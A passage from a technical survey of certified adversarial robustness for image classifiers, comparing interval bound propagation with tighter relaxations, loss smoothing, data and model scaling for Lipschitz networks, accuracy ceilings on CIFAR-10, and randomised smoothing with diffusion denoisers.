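The comparison of five relaxations is weak evidence on its own because, although each relaxation that lost to IBP has at least one of the two bad properties, the relaxations also differ in many other ways. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also modified IBP by widening every interval by up to ω before each ReLU. One version always widened by the full ω, which keeps the loss continuous. Others widened by less, so they were strictly tighter, but the amount of widening changed in jumps. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged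 over four runs.

| ω | Continuous | Tighter, few jumps | Tighter, many jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 57.0% |
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 79.6% | 11.3% |

Training had failed completely at 11.3%. This is direct evidence that frequent large jumps can outweigh an advantage in tightness, while a few jumps do little harm. It doesn't establish that CROWN's jumps are frequent or large enough to spoil training.

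Jovanović and colleagues modified existing relaxations to remove their bad properties, but none of the modified versions they tried beat IBP. For example, CROWN becomes continuous if it always uses the lower line z = s, even for inactive neurons, but the bounds are then much looser, and the networks trained with it were worse than those trained with ordinary CROWN.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss instead. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

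L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and can be differentiated any number of times, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. At w = 0.05 in the one-weight example, the original CROWN bound has a slope of 1. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −2.8 there, because the average includes values on the other side of the jump. Gradient ascent on the smoothed bound then moves w down, towards the better region.

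Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so they used two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) draws random changes e to the weights θ, evaluates the loss at θ + e and θ − e, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss, without computing its gradient. Each step explored only 128 directions, one per pair of evaluations, and training started from an adversarially trained network. RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights.

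On a three-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, ordinary training gave higher certified accuracy with IBP bounds (37.69%) than with CROWN bounds (36.72%). PGPE reversed this ranking, giving 38.95% with CROWN and 34.09% with IBP. At 8/255, CROWN led by only 0.44 points under PGPE, and its 22.19% was still below the 25.72% that IBP reached with ordinary training.

RGS worked better on larger networks:

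| Network | Parameters | Radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 6,800 | 2/255 | 37.69% | – | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| 5 layers | 281,000 | 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| 5 wider layers | 1.25 million | 2/255 | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |
| 5 layers | 281,000 | 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

At 2/255, CROWN with RGS beat the retuned MTL-IBP by 1.10 and 2.98 points on the two five-layer networks, so a tight relaxation can train better networks than IBP-based losses when the networks are the same size. Its best score, 59.34%, is still about five points below MTL-IBP's score on the usual seven-layer network.

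An experiment on MNIST supports the view that RGS helps by smoothing the loss. With RGS, certified accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 90.04% to 91.88% for CROWN but fell from 91.23% to 90.46% for IBP, whose loss was already smooth. If RGS improved training in general, IBP should have gained too.

Other results fit the explanation less well. On the smaller five-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN was already 7.80 points ahead of IBP without smoothing, and RGS added only 1.75. In theory, RGS also doesn't remove jumps. In the one-weight example, averaging the slopes on both sides gives about +0.7, which still has the wrong sign, because no slope reflects the drop between the two sides. Yet RGS did better than PGPE on the three-layer CIFAR-10 network. Balauca and colleagues suggest that PGPE learned too slowly, and they acknowledge that other causes of the paradox may remain.

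Training with tighter bounds takes a lot of computation. PGPE needed 5.6 GPU-hours per epoch on the three-layer CIFAR-10 network, or about 840 over the full 150 epochs, to train 6,800 parameters. RGS with CROWN took about 350 GPU-hours on the smaller five-layer network, compared with just over 3 for MTL-IBP on the same type of processor. RGS itself only doubles the computation, and most of the rest comes from calculating CROWN bounds, so Balauca and colleagues considered the seven-layer network infeasible.

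### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

At 8/255, smoothing the loss did not make CROWN training perform as well as IBP training, so the shape of the loss can't fully explain why IBP does better. IBP training also makes the network easier to certify.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2024), Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev measured this with a quantity called propagation tightness. For a network without ReLUs, it is

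propagation tightness = exact radius of the output interval / radius computed by IBP.

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a ReLU network, the definition assumes that each neuron stays active or inactive, as it is on the given image.

Suppose two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. If each input can change by ε, the output can change by 2ε. IBP gives each neuron a radius of 2ε and the output 4ε, so the propagation tightness is ½. The bound is loose because x₂ reaches the output along two paths that cancel, and IBP adds their sizes. If the second neuron computed x₁ + ½x₂ instead, nothing would cancel, and the exact and IBP radii would both be 3.5ε.

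With two affine layers, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. This is a severe restriction because, if no weight is zero, all the neurons that feed one output must have the same pattern of positive and negative weights over the pixels, or that pattern with every sign flipped. A neuron that adds up brightness over a patch and a neuron that detects an edge by subtracting one side of the patch from the other couldn't both contribute to the same output. Training doesn't have to make IBP exact, but each step towards exactness makes some useful combinations of features harder to express.

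Switching a neuron off also removes a conflict, because an inactive neuron blocks every path through it. Mao and colleagues found in their benchmark that networks trained for certification have fewer active neurons on a given image. Such networks are easier to verify but use less of their capacity.

Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev proved that, for networks without ReLUs, propagation tightness falls with width and depth at random initialisation and improves with IBP training. Melis and colleagues note that training methods that don't use IBP fail to improve tightness. Jovanović and colleagues found a similar contrast on MNIST, where IBP certified 0.4% of images at radius 0.3 on a convolutional network trained with DeepZ and none on one trained with CROWN.

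The amount of this constraint a network needs depends on the radius. MTL-IBP, which gives the IBP loss less weight, clearly beat plain IBP at 2/255 but only barely at 8/255. Mao and colleagues conclude that training has to reduce the constraint cleverly, especially at large radii. Simply removing it can leave a network that no verifier can certify.

Balauca and colleagues similarly suggest, from their results at 8/255, that CROWN doesn't constrain the network enough at that radius, where they expect many more neurons to be unstable. An L1 penalty on the weights probably can't replace the constraint, since the benchmark had already tuned that penalty for MTL-IBP. When they started from an IBP-trained network and continued with CROWN and RGS, certified accuracy rose from 29.12% to 29.25% and standard accuracy from 41.05% to 41.66%. This is consistent with their explanation, because IBP had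 already constrained the network, but the gains are too small to be strong evidence.

### What interval bounds can represent

Another possible reason for low certified accuracy is that a relaxation may be unable to certify certain functions, no matter which network computes them. However, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on that box.

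Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that IBP can't prove. In one example, the points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network's score must be positive around the outer points and negative around the middle one. For any α below 1, the intervals of radius α around the points don't touch, and the function |x| − 1 has the right sign on all three. But no single ReLU network lets IBP prove that the signs are right for every α < 1.

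The usual way to write the function is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. On the interval from −α to α, IBP lets both ReLUs reach α at once and gives an upper bound of 2α − 1. This is negative only for α < ½. Other networks can do better, but an argument in three steps rules out complete success:

1. If the network is correct for every α < 1, its output must be 0 at x = 1 and x = −1, where the signs change.
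2. If IBP succeeds for every α < 1, its upper bound for the whole interval from −1 to 1 must be 0 as well, so the bound equals the output at both ends.
3. IBP adds up the worst case of each neuron separately. Its bound can equal the output at x = 1 only if every neuron that still affects the bound as α approaches 1 is at its own worst case there. The same holds at x = −1. Tracing this back through the layers, the input itself would have to be at the same end of its range at both points, which is impossible.

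This is consistent with the positive result because, for any fixed α < 1, IBP can certify all three points on some network, though a larger α may require a different network. The 2021 paper proves a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For every α < 1, there are finite sets of points, at least 2 apart, that IBP cannot certify at radius α on any such network.

### What tighter relaxations can represent

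The triangle relaxation gives an exact upper bound for |x| − 1. It bounds the two ReLUs above by (α + x)/2 and (α − x)/2, which sum to α, so the upper bound is α − 1. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev show that tighter relaxations can analyse more functions of one input exactly. But they also prove that even the triangle, the tightest relaxation of a single neuron, cannot analyse some simple functions of several inputs exactly. For example, no ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every input box.

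For instance, the network f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Extra neurons can correct this bound for one box. On these inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − f) computes the same maximum, and its upper bound is 1. But on the smaller box where both inputs range from 0 to ½, its upper bound is still 0.75 instead of 0.5.

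A multi-neuron constraint makes the bound on the first box exact. The output is the sum of x₂ and the activation, and the constraint limits this sum to at most 1. In general, a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it), so a relaxation that computes the hull of the last hidden layer's possible values gives exact bounds on the output.

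The difficulty returns when another ReLU layer follows. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

0.25 − min(a, b) = 0.25 − a + ReLU(a − b).

a and b are never both nonzero, so the margin is always 0.25. The possible pairs (a, b) form two line segments that meet at (0, 0). Their convex hull is a triangle that includes the impossible pair (½, ½), where the margin would be −0.25. A relaxation that replaces the first layer's values with their convex hull therefore cannot prove that the margin is positive, even if it treats the next layer exactly.

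Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved in 2025 that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete in general, even if they compute the best convex constraints for any fixed, finite number of neurons and layers. They also showed two ways to fix this, which are to add a polynomial number of suitable neurons without changing the function or to divide the input region into convex pieces. In the last example, dividing the range at x = 0 is enough, because min(a, b) is then exactly zero in each half.

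### Do these limits explain the scores?

The representation theorems can't explain the paradox, because they rank tighter relaxations higher. The triangle relaxation can represent functions that IBP can't, and multi-neuron constraints can represent still more. If representation determined training results, tighter relaxations would also train better networks at 8/255.

These negative results are also weak evidence about the low scores in general. Most of them concern exact bounds, while a certificate needs only a positive bound. They also concern small constructed functions, like the theorem about Boolean functions and ℓ∞-limited affine layers. Nobody has shown that classifying CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 or 8/255 requires a function of this kind. The positive result for IBP has a similar weakness, since it doesn't guarantee that the network would be of practical size or that training would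 find it.

The main practical response to all of these limits is to run branch and bound after training. Because splitting makes verification exact, it can certify networks that IBP cannot, such as the MTL-IBP network at 2/255. De Palma describes how newer methods rely on this step for better trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy.

Branch and bound can't change the weights, however, and the computing time it needs limits how far training can relax the constraint. At 8/255, a perfect verifier would add less than a point to AD-CERT's score, so a larger gain requires a different network. Training still has to make that network easy enough to verify, and at this radius the IBP loss has so far done this more reliably than any tighter relaxation.

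## How data, model size and computing cost limit certified accuracy

Besides changing the bounds, researchers can try to improve the network by training on more images or using more parameters. So far, both have helped more in the ℓ2 norm than in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Extra training images

For the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, extra data helped most at the largest radius:

| Measure | 50,000 images only | With extra data | Gain |
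|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 85.0% | 88.2% | 3.2 |
| Certified, ℓ2 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |
| Certified, ℓ2 72/255 | 58.8% | 68.0% | 9.2 |
| Certified, ℓ2 108/255 | 43.3% | 54.9% | 11.6 |

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) generated the extra images for *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images. They trained it only on the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, so the generated images are new variations on those photographs. They then used a separate classifier, first trained on 940 million other photographs, to remove the 20% of the generated images that fitted their intended class least well.

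Each choice was tested on an enlarged LiResNet at ℓ2 radius 36/255. IDDPM and EDM are both diffusion models, but EDM's images are closer to real photographs.

| Generator | Filtered | Real to generated images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | real only | 69.2% |
| IDDPM | no | 1 : 1 | 75.6% |
| IDDPM | yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9% |
| EDM | no | 1 : 1 | 76.1% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5% |
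| EDM | yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1% |
| EDM | yes | generated only | 75.4% |

The filter is the only step that uses outside photographs, and it added 0.3 to 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from images derived from the original training set. Training on generated images alone beat training on the real ones by 6.2 points.

### Overfitting or underfitting

Without extra data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 72/255 and 2.6 points at 108/255. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues attribute the declines to robust overfitting caused by the small dataset. In robust overfitting, a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones, which can happen when it widens its margins by learning details of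 particular photographs.

The large gains from extra data at 72/255 and 108/255 support this explanation, but the paper doesn't report certified accuracy on the training images, which would be more direct evidence. The number of training images also can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 too, with a tenth as many per class, yet the same increase in network size raised certified accuracy there by 2.8, 1.4 and 0.4 points at the three radii. Overfitting may become serious only once a network can fit most of its training images, which is harder with 100 classes. The larger CIFAR-10 network may also have reached a different trade-off, with higher standard accuracy and smaller margins.

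In 2024, Hu and colleagues gave almost the opposite explanation for the benefit of generated images. They argue that Lipschitz networks underfit, using much of their limited capacity on unusual photographs and ones near a class boundary. Generated images are easier on average, so adding them leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. But they also blame overfitting for the lower score when training on generated images alone, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the networks underfit.

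The explanations may apply to different networks, since the original LiResNet could not fit the CIFAR-10 training set and LipNeXt is much larger. One test would be to remove the hardest real photographs without adding any images. If the benefit comes from easier images, certified accuracy should rise.

### Extra data in the ℓ∞ norm

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained existing deterministic defences with additional generated images. They improved on the best earlier certified accuracy by 3.95 percentage points at ℓ2 radius 36/255 and 1.39 points at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Later networks have overtaken the ℓ2 result. The ℓ∞ result came from SortNet, whose certified accuracy rose from 40.39% to 41.78%. This gain is more than four times the difference between the best and the median of SortNet's original eight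 runs, so it probably isn't due to chance.

Altstidl and colleagues found that the generalisation gap (the difference between a network's training and test accuracy) before adding data was a good predictor of how much the extra data would help. A network that does equally badly on both sets has little to gain from more images.

This may also apply to ReLU networks trained with IBP. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly. They reduced this with an L1 penalty on the weights, which they strengthened until training and test performance roughly matched. For plain IBP, the penalty had different effects at the two radii:

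| Weight of the L1 penalty | Certified, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.45% | 35.28% |
| 0.000001 | 55.99% | 34.36% |
| 0.000002 | 55.01% | – |
| 0.000005 | 54.11% | – |

A weak penalty helped slightly at 2/255, but even the weakest one lowered the score at 8/255. These are single runs, and the smaller differences could be chance. Still, they suggest that IBP already constrains the network so much at 8/255 that overfitting isn't the main problem. If so, extra images would add little at that radius, though they might help more at 2/255. This is untested, because none of the leading ReLU networks at either radius was trained on extra data.

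### Larger Lipschitz networks

Theory suggests that robust networks need more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network with p parameters that closely fits n examples of d values each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(nd/p). For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so the bound is about 7.7 for a network with 2.6 million parameters and 1 for one with 154 million. These figures are rough because the formula omits constant factors. The theorem also concerns networks that fit the random errors in their training labels, which a network doesn't have to do to classify new images well.

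Experiments also show that networks need far fewer parameters for accuracy than for large margins. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* describes a 1-Lipschitz network with 2.3 million parameters that reached 91.5% standard accuracy but certified no images at ℓ2 radius 36/255. A network with 41.3 million parameters, trained for robustness, certified 64.3% at that radius. The original BCOP network had 2.6 million parameters and certified 58.2%. Size may not explain all of the 6.1-point improvement, because faster code also allowed larger batches and quicker training.

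The SLL networks give a cleaner comparison because they come in four sizes. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 62.6% with 41 million parameters to 64.3% with 78 million, 65.0% with 118 million and 65.8% with 236 million, or about 1.3 points for each doubling of the parameter count. These scores may be slightly too high, because Hu and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that let layers exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1. The LipNeXt paper lists 64.8% for the largest network.

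The placement of extra parameters also affects certified accuracy. LiResNet gained little from more than about a dozen convolutional blocks. A possible explanation, given in the 2024 paper, is that any looseness in each block's Lipschitz bound multiplies with depth, so training constrains a deep network too much. Adding eight fully connected layers near the output raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.4 percentage points, but increasing the number to 16 added only another 0.3.

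### Do LipNeXt's gains continue?

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt's gains don't saturate as the network grows. Their main evidence comes from 400 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They varied the width (the number of channels) and the depth separately:

| Parameters (approximate) | Width, with 32 layers | Certified | Layers, with width 2,048 | Certified |
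|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

The claim holds over this range for width, where each doubling of the parameters adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points, but not for depth, where the gain shrinks from 2.3 points to nothing. On all 1,000 classes, widening the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

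The CIFAR-10 results alone don't support the claim:

| Change in size | Extra data | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 million | no | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| 256 to 512 million | yes | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

With extra data, the larger network has higher certified accuracy at every radius, but two sizes are too few to show whether the gains are slowing down. The gains are also small at the larger radii. If each further doubling in size added 0.9 points at 108/255, raising certified accuracy by ten points would take about 11 doublings, to roughly a trillion parameters. Training at least four sizes with the same extra data would be a fairer test of whether the gains slow down.

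### Larger ReLU networks

Model size has also affected the certified accuracy of ReLU networks. The table compares the five-layer network that Balauca and colleagues used with the usual seven-layer network from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | IBP, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 29.12% | 29.62% |
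| 7 layers | over 10 million | 55.99% | 64.41% | 35.28% | 35.41% |

The larger network gains more than ten points at 2/255 and about six at 8/255. The leading ReLU methods all use this seven-layer network, so their scores don't show how much an even larger one would help. Adding layers is unpromising because it quickly loosens IBP bounds. Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev therefore proposed making IBP-trained networks wider instead of deeper.

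Extra width may be partly wasted at 8/255. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active when the radius was large and the task required them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did this, but none of the certified training methods that Mao and colleagues tested did. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, because Lipschitz-based networks do better and a robust teacher didn't clearly raise certified accuracy. He kept the network's size fixed, so his results don't rule out a benefit from width.

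### The cost of training with bounds

IBP bounds add little computation to training, but attacks can add a lot. At 2/255, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues uses eight PGD steps from each of three starting points. That makes 24 passes forwards and backwards through the network for each training image, so in a method like MTL-IBP the attack takes most of the training time. However, Mao and colleagues note that a single-step attack gives similar results in certified training, perhaps because certified training makes the loss smoother around each image.

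Bounds based on linear relaxations take more computation than IBP. CROWN-IBP originally needed a separate bound for each wrong class. Loss fusion, introduced later, bounds the training loss directly, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes. Full CROWN still needs far more computation. Judging by the training times Balauca and colleagues report for the five-layer network, CROWN would take over 50 times as long as MTL-IBP, even without gradient smoothing.

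Computing time also limits tuning, which raised plain IBP's certified accuracy by about three points at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method. MTL-IBP took 3 hours on the five-layer network, so 300 trials would take 38 days on one processor. CROWN with smoothing took 350 hours, so the same number would take 12 years. Some of the remaining difference between tight bounds and IBP could therefore be due to methods with tight bounds taking too long to tune thoroughly.

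### The cost of orthogonal layers

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* compares several orthogonal layers in ResNet-34, a standard residual network, with batches of 128 images. The paper introduces AOC, an extension of BCOP.

| Convolution | Time per training step | Training memory | Time to classify a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
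| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
| BCOP | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

AOC computes its orthogonal kernel once per training step, regardless of batch size. With batches of 512 images, it took 13% longer than an ordinary convolution, while BCOP took about twice as long. Cayley and SOC layers do their extra work on every image, so that work grows with the number and size of the images. The timing test used images with 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, which puts Cayley and SOC at a disadvantage. The differences are likely to be smaller on CIFAR-10.

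A slow layer can reduce certified accuracy if training time is limited. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each layer equal training time instead of an equal number of epochs. A layer that takes twice as long per step then gets half as many steps, so a slow implementation can make a good layer look worse than it is.

More computation doesn't always give higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues compares ways of making the fully connected layers of LiResNet orthogonal. Their own method, based on the Cholesky decomposition, took 32.4 seconds per epoch on one A100 processor and reached 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255. Cayley layers took 37.8 seconds and reached 77.2%, while matrix exponentials took 51.2 seconds and reached 78.1%. Over 800 epochs, the fastest method would take about 7 hours and the slowest about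 11.

LipNeXt makes it practical to train much larger networks. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million. Hu and colleagues credit this partly to 16-bit arithmetic. BRO's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision, and LiResNet's training sometimes overflowed in 16 bits. The LipNeXt paper gives no training times for CIFAR-10, but its 512-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network is half the size of this ImageNet model and works on smaller images. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on ℓ2 certified accuracy at present.

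### Does CIFAR-10 itself set a ceiling?

If two photographs of different classes were less than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them would overlap, and no classifier could be right throughout both, however much data or computation were available.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distances between CIFAR-10 images with different labels. The closest such pair in the training set was 0.212 apart, or about 54/255, and the closest such pair of a test image and a training image was 0.220 apart. Certification at 8/255 requires a separation of only 16/255. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest training image would therefore be correct on all the training images and robust at radii up to almost 27/255.

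The same classifier could still fail on the test images. Each test image is far from every training image of another class, but it may be even farther from the training images of its own class. The measurement therefore proves that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the training images, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn one that works on new photographs. It also covers only 60,000 images, and other photographs could lie much closer to the boundary between two classes.

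Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of images and labels. It is above zero when some images could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness raises it, because each image's label must then hold throughout a ball around that image.

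For example, one class might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 on a line and another from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches at 1 makes no errors, but at radius 0.1 it isn't robust on the tenth of each class closest to the boundary. Moving the boundary helps one class and hurts the other equally, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 90%. If the classes were more than 0.2 apart, the maximum would be 100%.

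Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They compare this ceiling with SABR's published 62.84% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. AD-CERT reaches 65.08%, so if the estimate is right, certified training at this radius can improve on it by at most 2.41 percentage points.

The estimate depends on knowing how the classes are distributed, including in the regions between the available photographs. Nobody knows the true distribution over 3,072 pixel values, and a model that spreads the classes too widely will overestimate their overlap. The measured separation doesn't rule out a real overlap either, because 60,000 images are so sparse in that many dimensions that the sample could miss it.

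Accuracy under attack gives a better reason to doubt the ceiling, which applies to true robust accuracy as well as certified accuracy. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues kept about 74% at 8/255, and any image robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. If the ceiling is correct, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images on each network, apart from sampling error. This is possible, but attacks on adversarially trained networks have usually missed fewer.

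Human judgements also suggest that the ceiling is too low. The ceiling implies that, for about a third of photographs, changing each pixel value by at most two levels would be enough to prevent any classifier from being reliably correct. But the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues pointed to a limit near 90% at 8/255, and the limit at 2/255 must be at least as high. The study doesn't disprove the ceiling, because its attack may not have found the most ambiguous allowed version of each photograph.

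## Randomised smoothing compared with deterministic certificates

Randomised smoothing derives a certificate from a classifier's votes on noisy copies of an image. It computes no bounds inside the network, so it avoids loose relaxations and restrictions on the layers. But it runs the network thousands of times for each image, and each certificate holds only with a chosen probability.

### Certifying a majority vote

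The method accepts any classifier f, known as the base classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate in use today. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy of the image, add to each of its 3,072 values an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
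2. Classify a small number of copies and take the most frequent class as the prediction.
3. Classify a much larger number of fresh copies and count how many get that class. The count gives a lower bound p on the probability that f assigns the class to a random copy.
4. If p is above ½, certify the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

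To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier that is consistent with the votes. Suppose f labels at least a share p of the noisy copies as "cat", and an attacker moves the image by δ. The classifier that loses the most cat votes is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of cat votes after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, moving the image by 0.3 lowers the share from 99% to 87% at worst, and moving it by 0.58 lowers it to 50%.

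The score Φ⁻¹(p) thus falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ. The certificate has the same form as the margin certificate for Lipschitz networks. Smoothing gets its constant by averaging over the noise, which works for any f, whereas a Lipschitz network needs restrictions on every layer.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from f's vote shares alone. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original input but a different majority at the perturbed input.

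### Samples, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson lower confidence bound, p. If all n copies get the same class, p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted probability of failure. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993, Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95.

The experiments in *RRISE* (2026) use between 500 and 10,000 copies. The table gives the largest possible radius for those numbers at the same σ and α, which is reached when every copy gets the same class.

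| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.63% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 99.86% | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |

Using ten times as many noisy copies increases the certified radius by only 0.15 to 0.2. Certifying a radius of 1 would take about 218,000 copies, all classified the same way, so larger radii require a larger σ instead.

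With α = 0.001, up to ten certificates in 10,000 may overstate the radius on average. When this happens, the proof no longer rules out an adversarial example within the stated radius, though there may not be one. Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unacceptable where security is critical. They add that reducing it takes significantly more copies, but for a unanimous vote the bound depends on α^(1/n), so doubling the number of copies reduces the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Tripling it gives one in a billion, though the probability never reaches zero.

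A smoothed classifier's prediction also comes from a sample. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), the classifier counts the votes for the two leading classes and abstains unless a statistical test shows a clear winner. With 100 copies and a threshold of 0.001, it would answer after a vote of 70 to 30 but abstain after 60 to 40. A deterministic network always gives an answer, even when a verifier fails to certify it.

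### Removing the noise before classifying

Noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each pixel value by tens of brightness levels, and its ℓ2 length is about 14, far larger than any radius that smoothing with it can certify. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so early smoothing methods trained the base classifier on them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that this makes it impractical to use an already trained network.

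Denoised smoothing, introduced by Salman and colleagues in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one made of two networks. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to recover a clean image x from

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the step t sets the amount of noise. To match a given σ, they choose the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiply the noisy image by √α_t. The model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.25 becomes 0.5 on its scale, and α_t is 0.8.

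A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues use one to estimate the clean image in a single step, which is much faster and gave higher accuracy. They suggest that further steps can only destroy information about the original, since each one adds a little new noise.

Randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a majority vote over noisy copies of it, achieved better results on CIFAR-10 over the years up to 2022. SmoothAdv trains the base classifier on attacks against this vote, and Boosting combines several networks.

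| Method | Data beyond CIFAR-10 | Certified, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | no | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | no | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | yes | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% |
| Boosting (2022) | no | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, ready-made networks | yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% |

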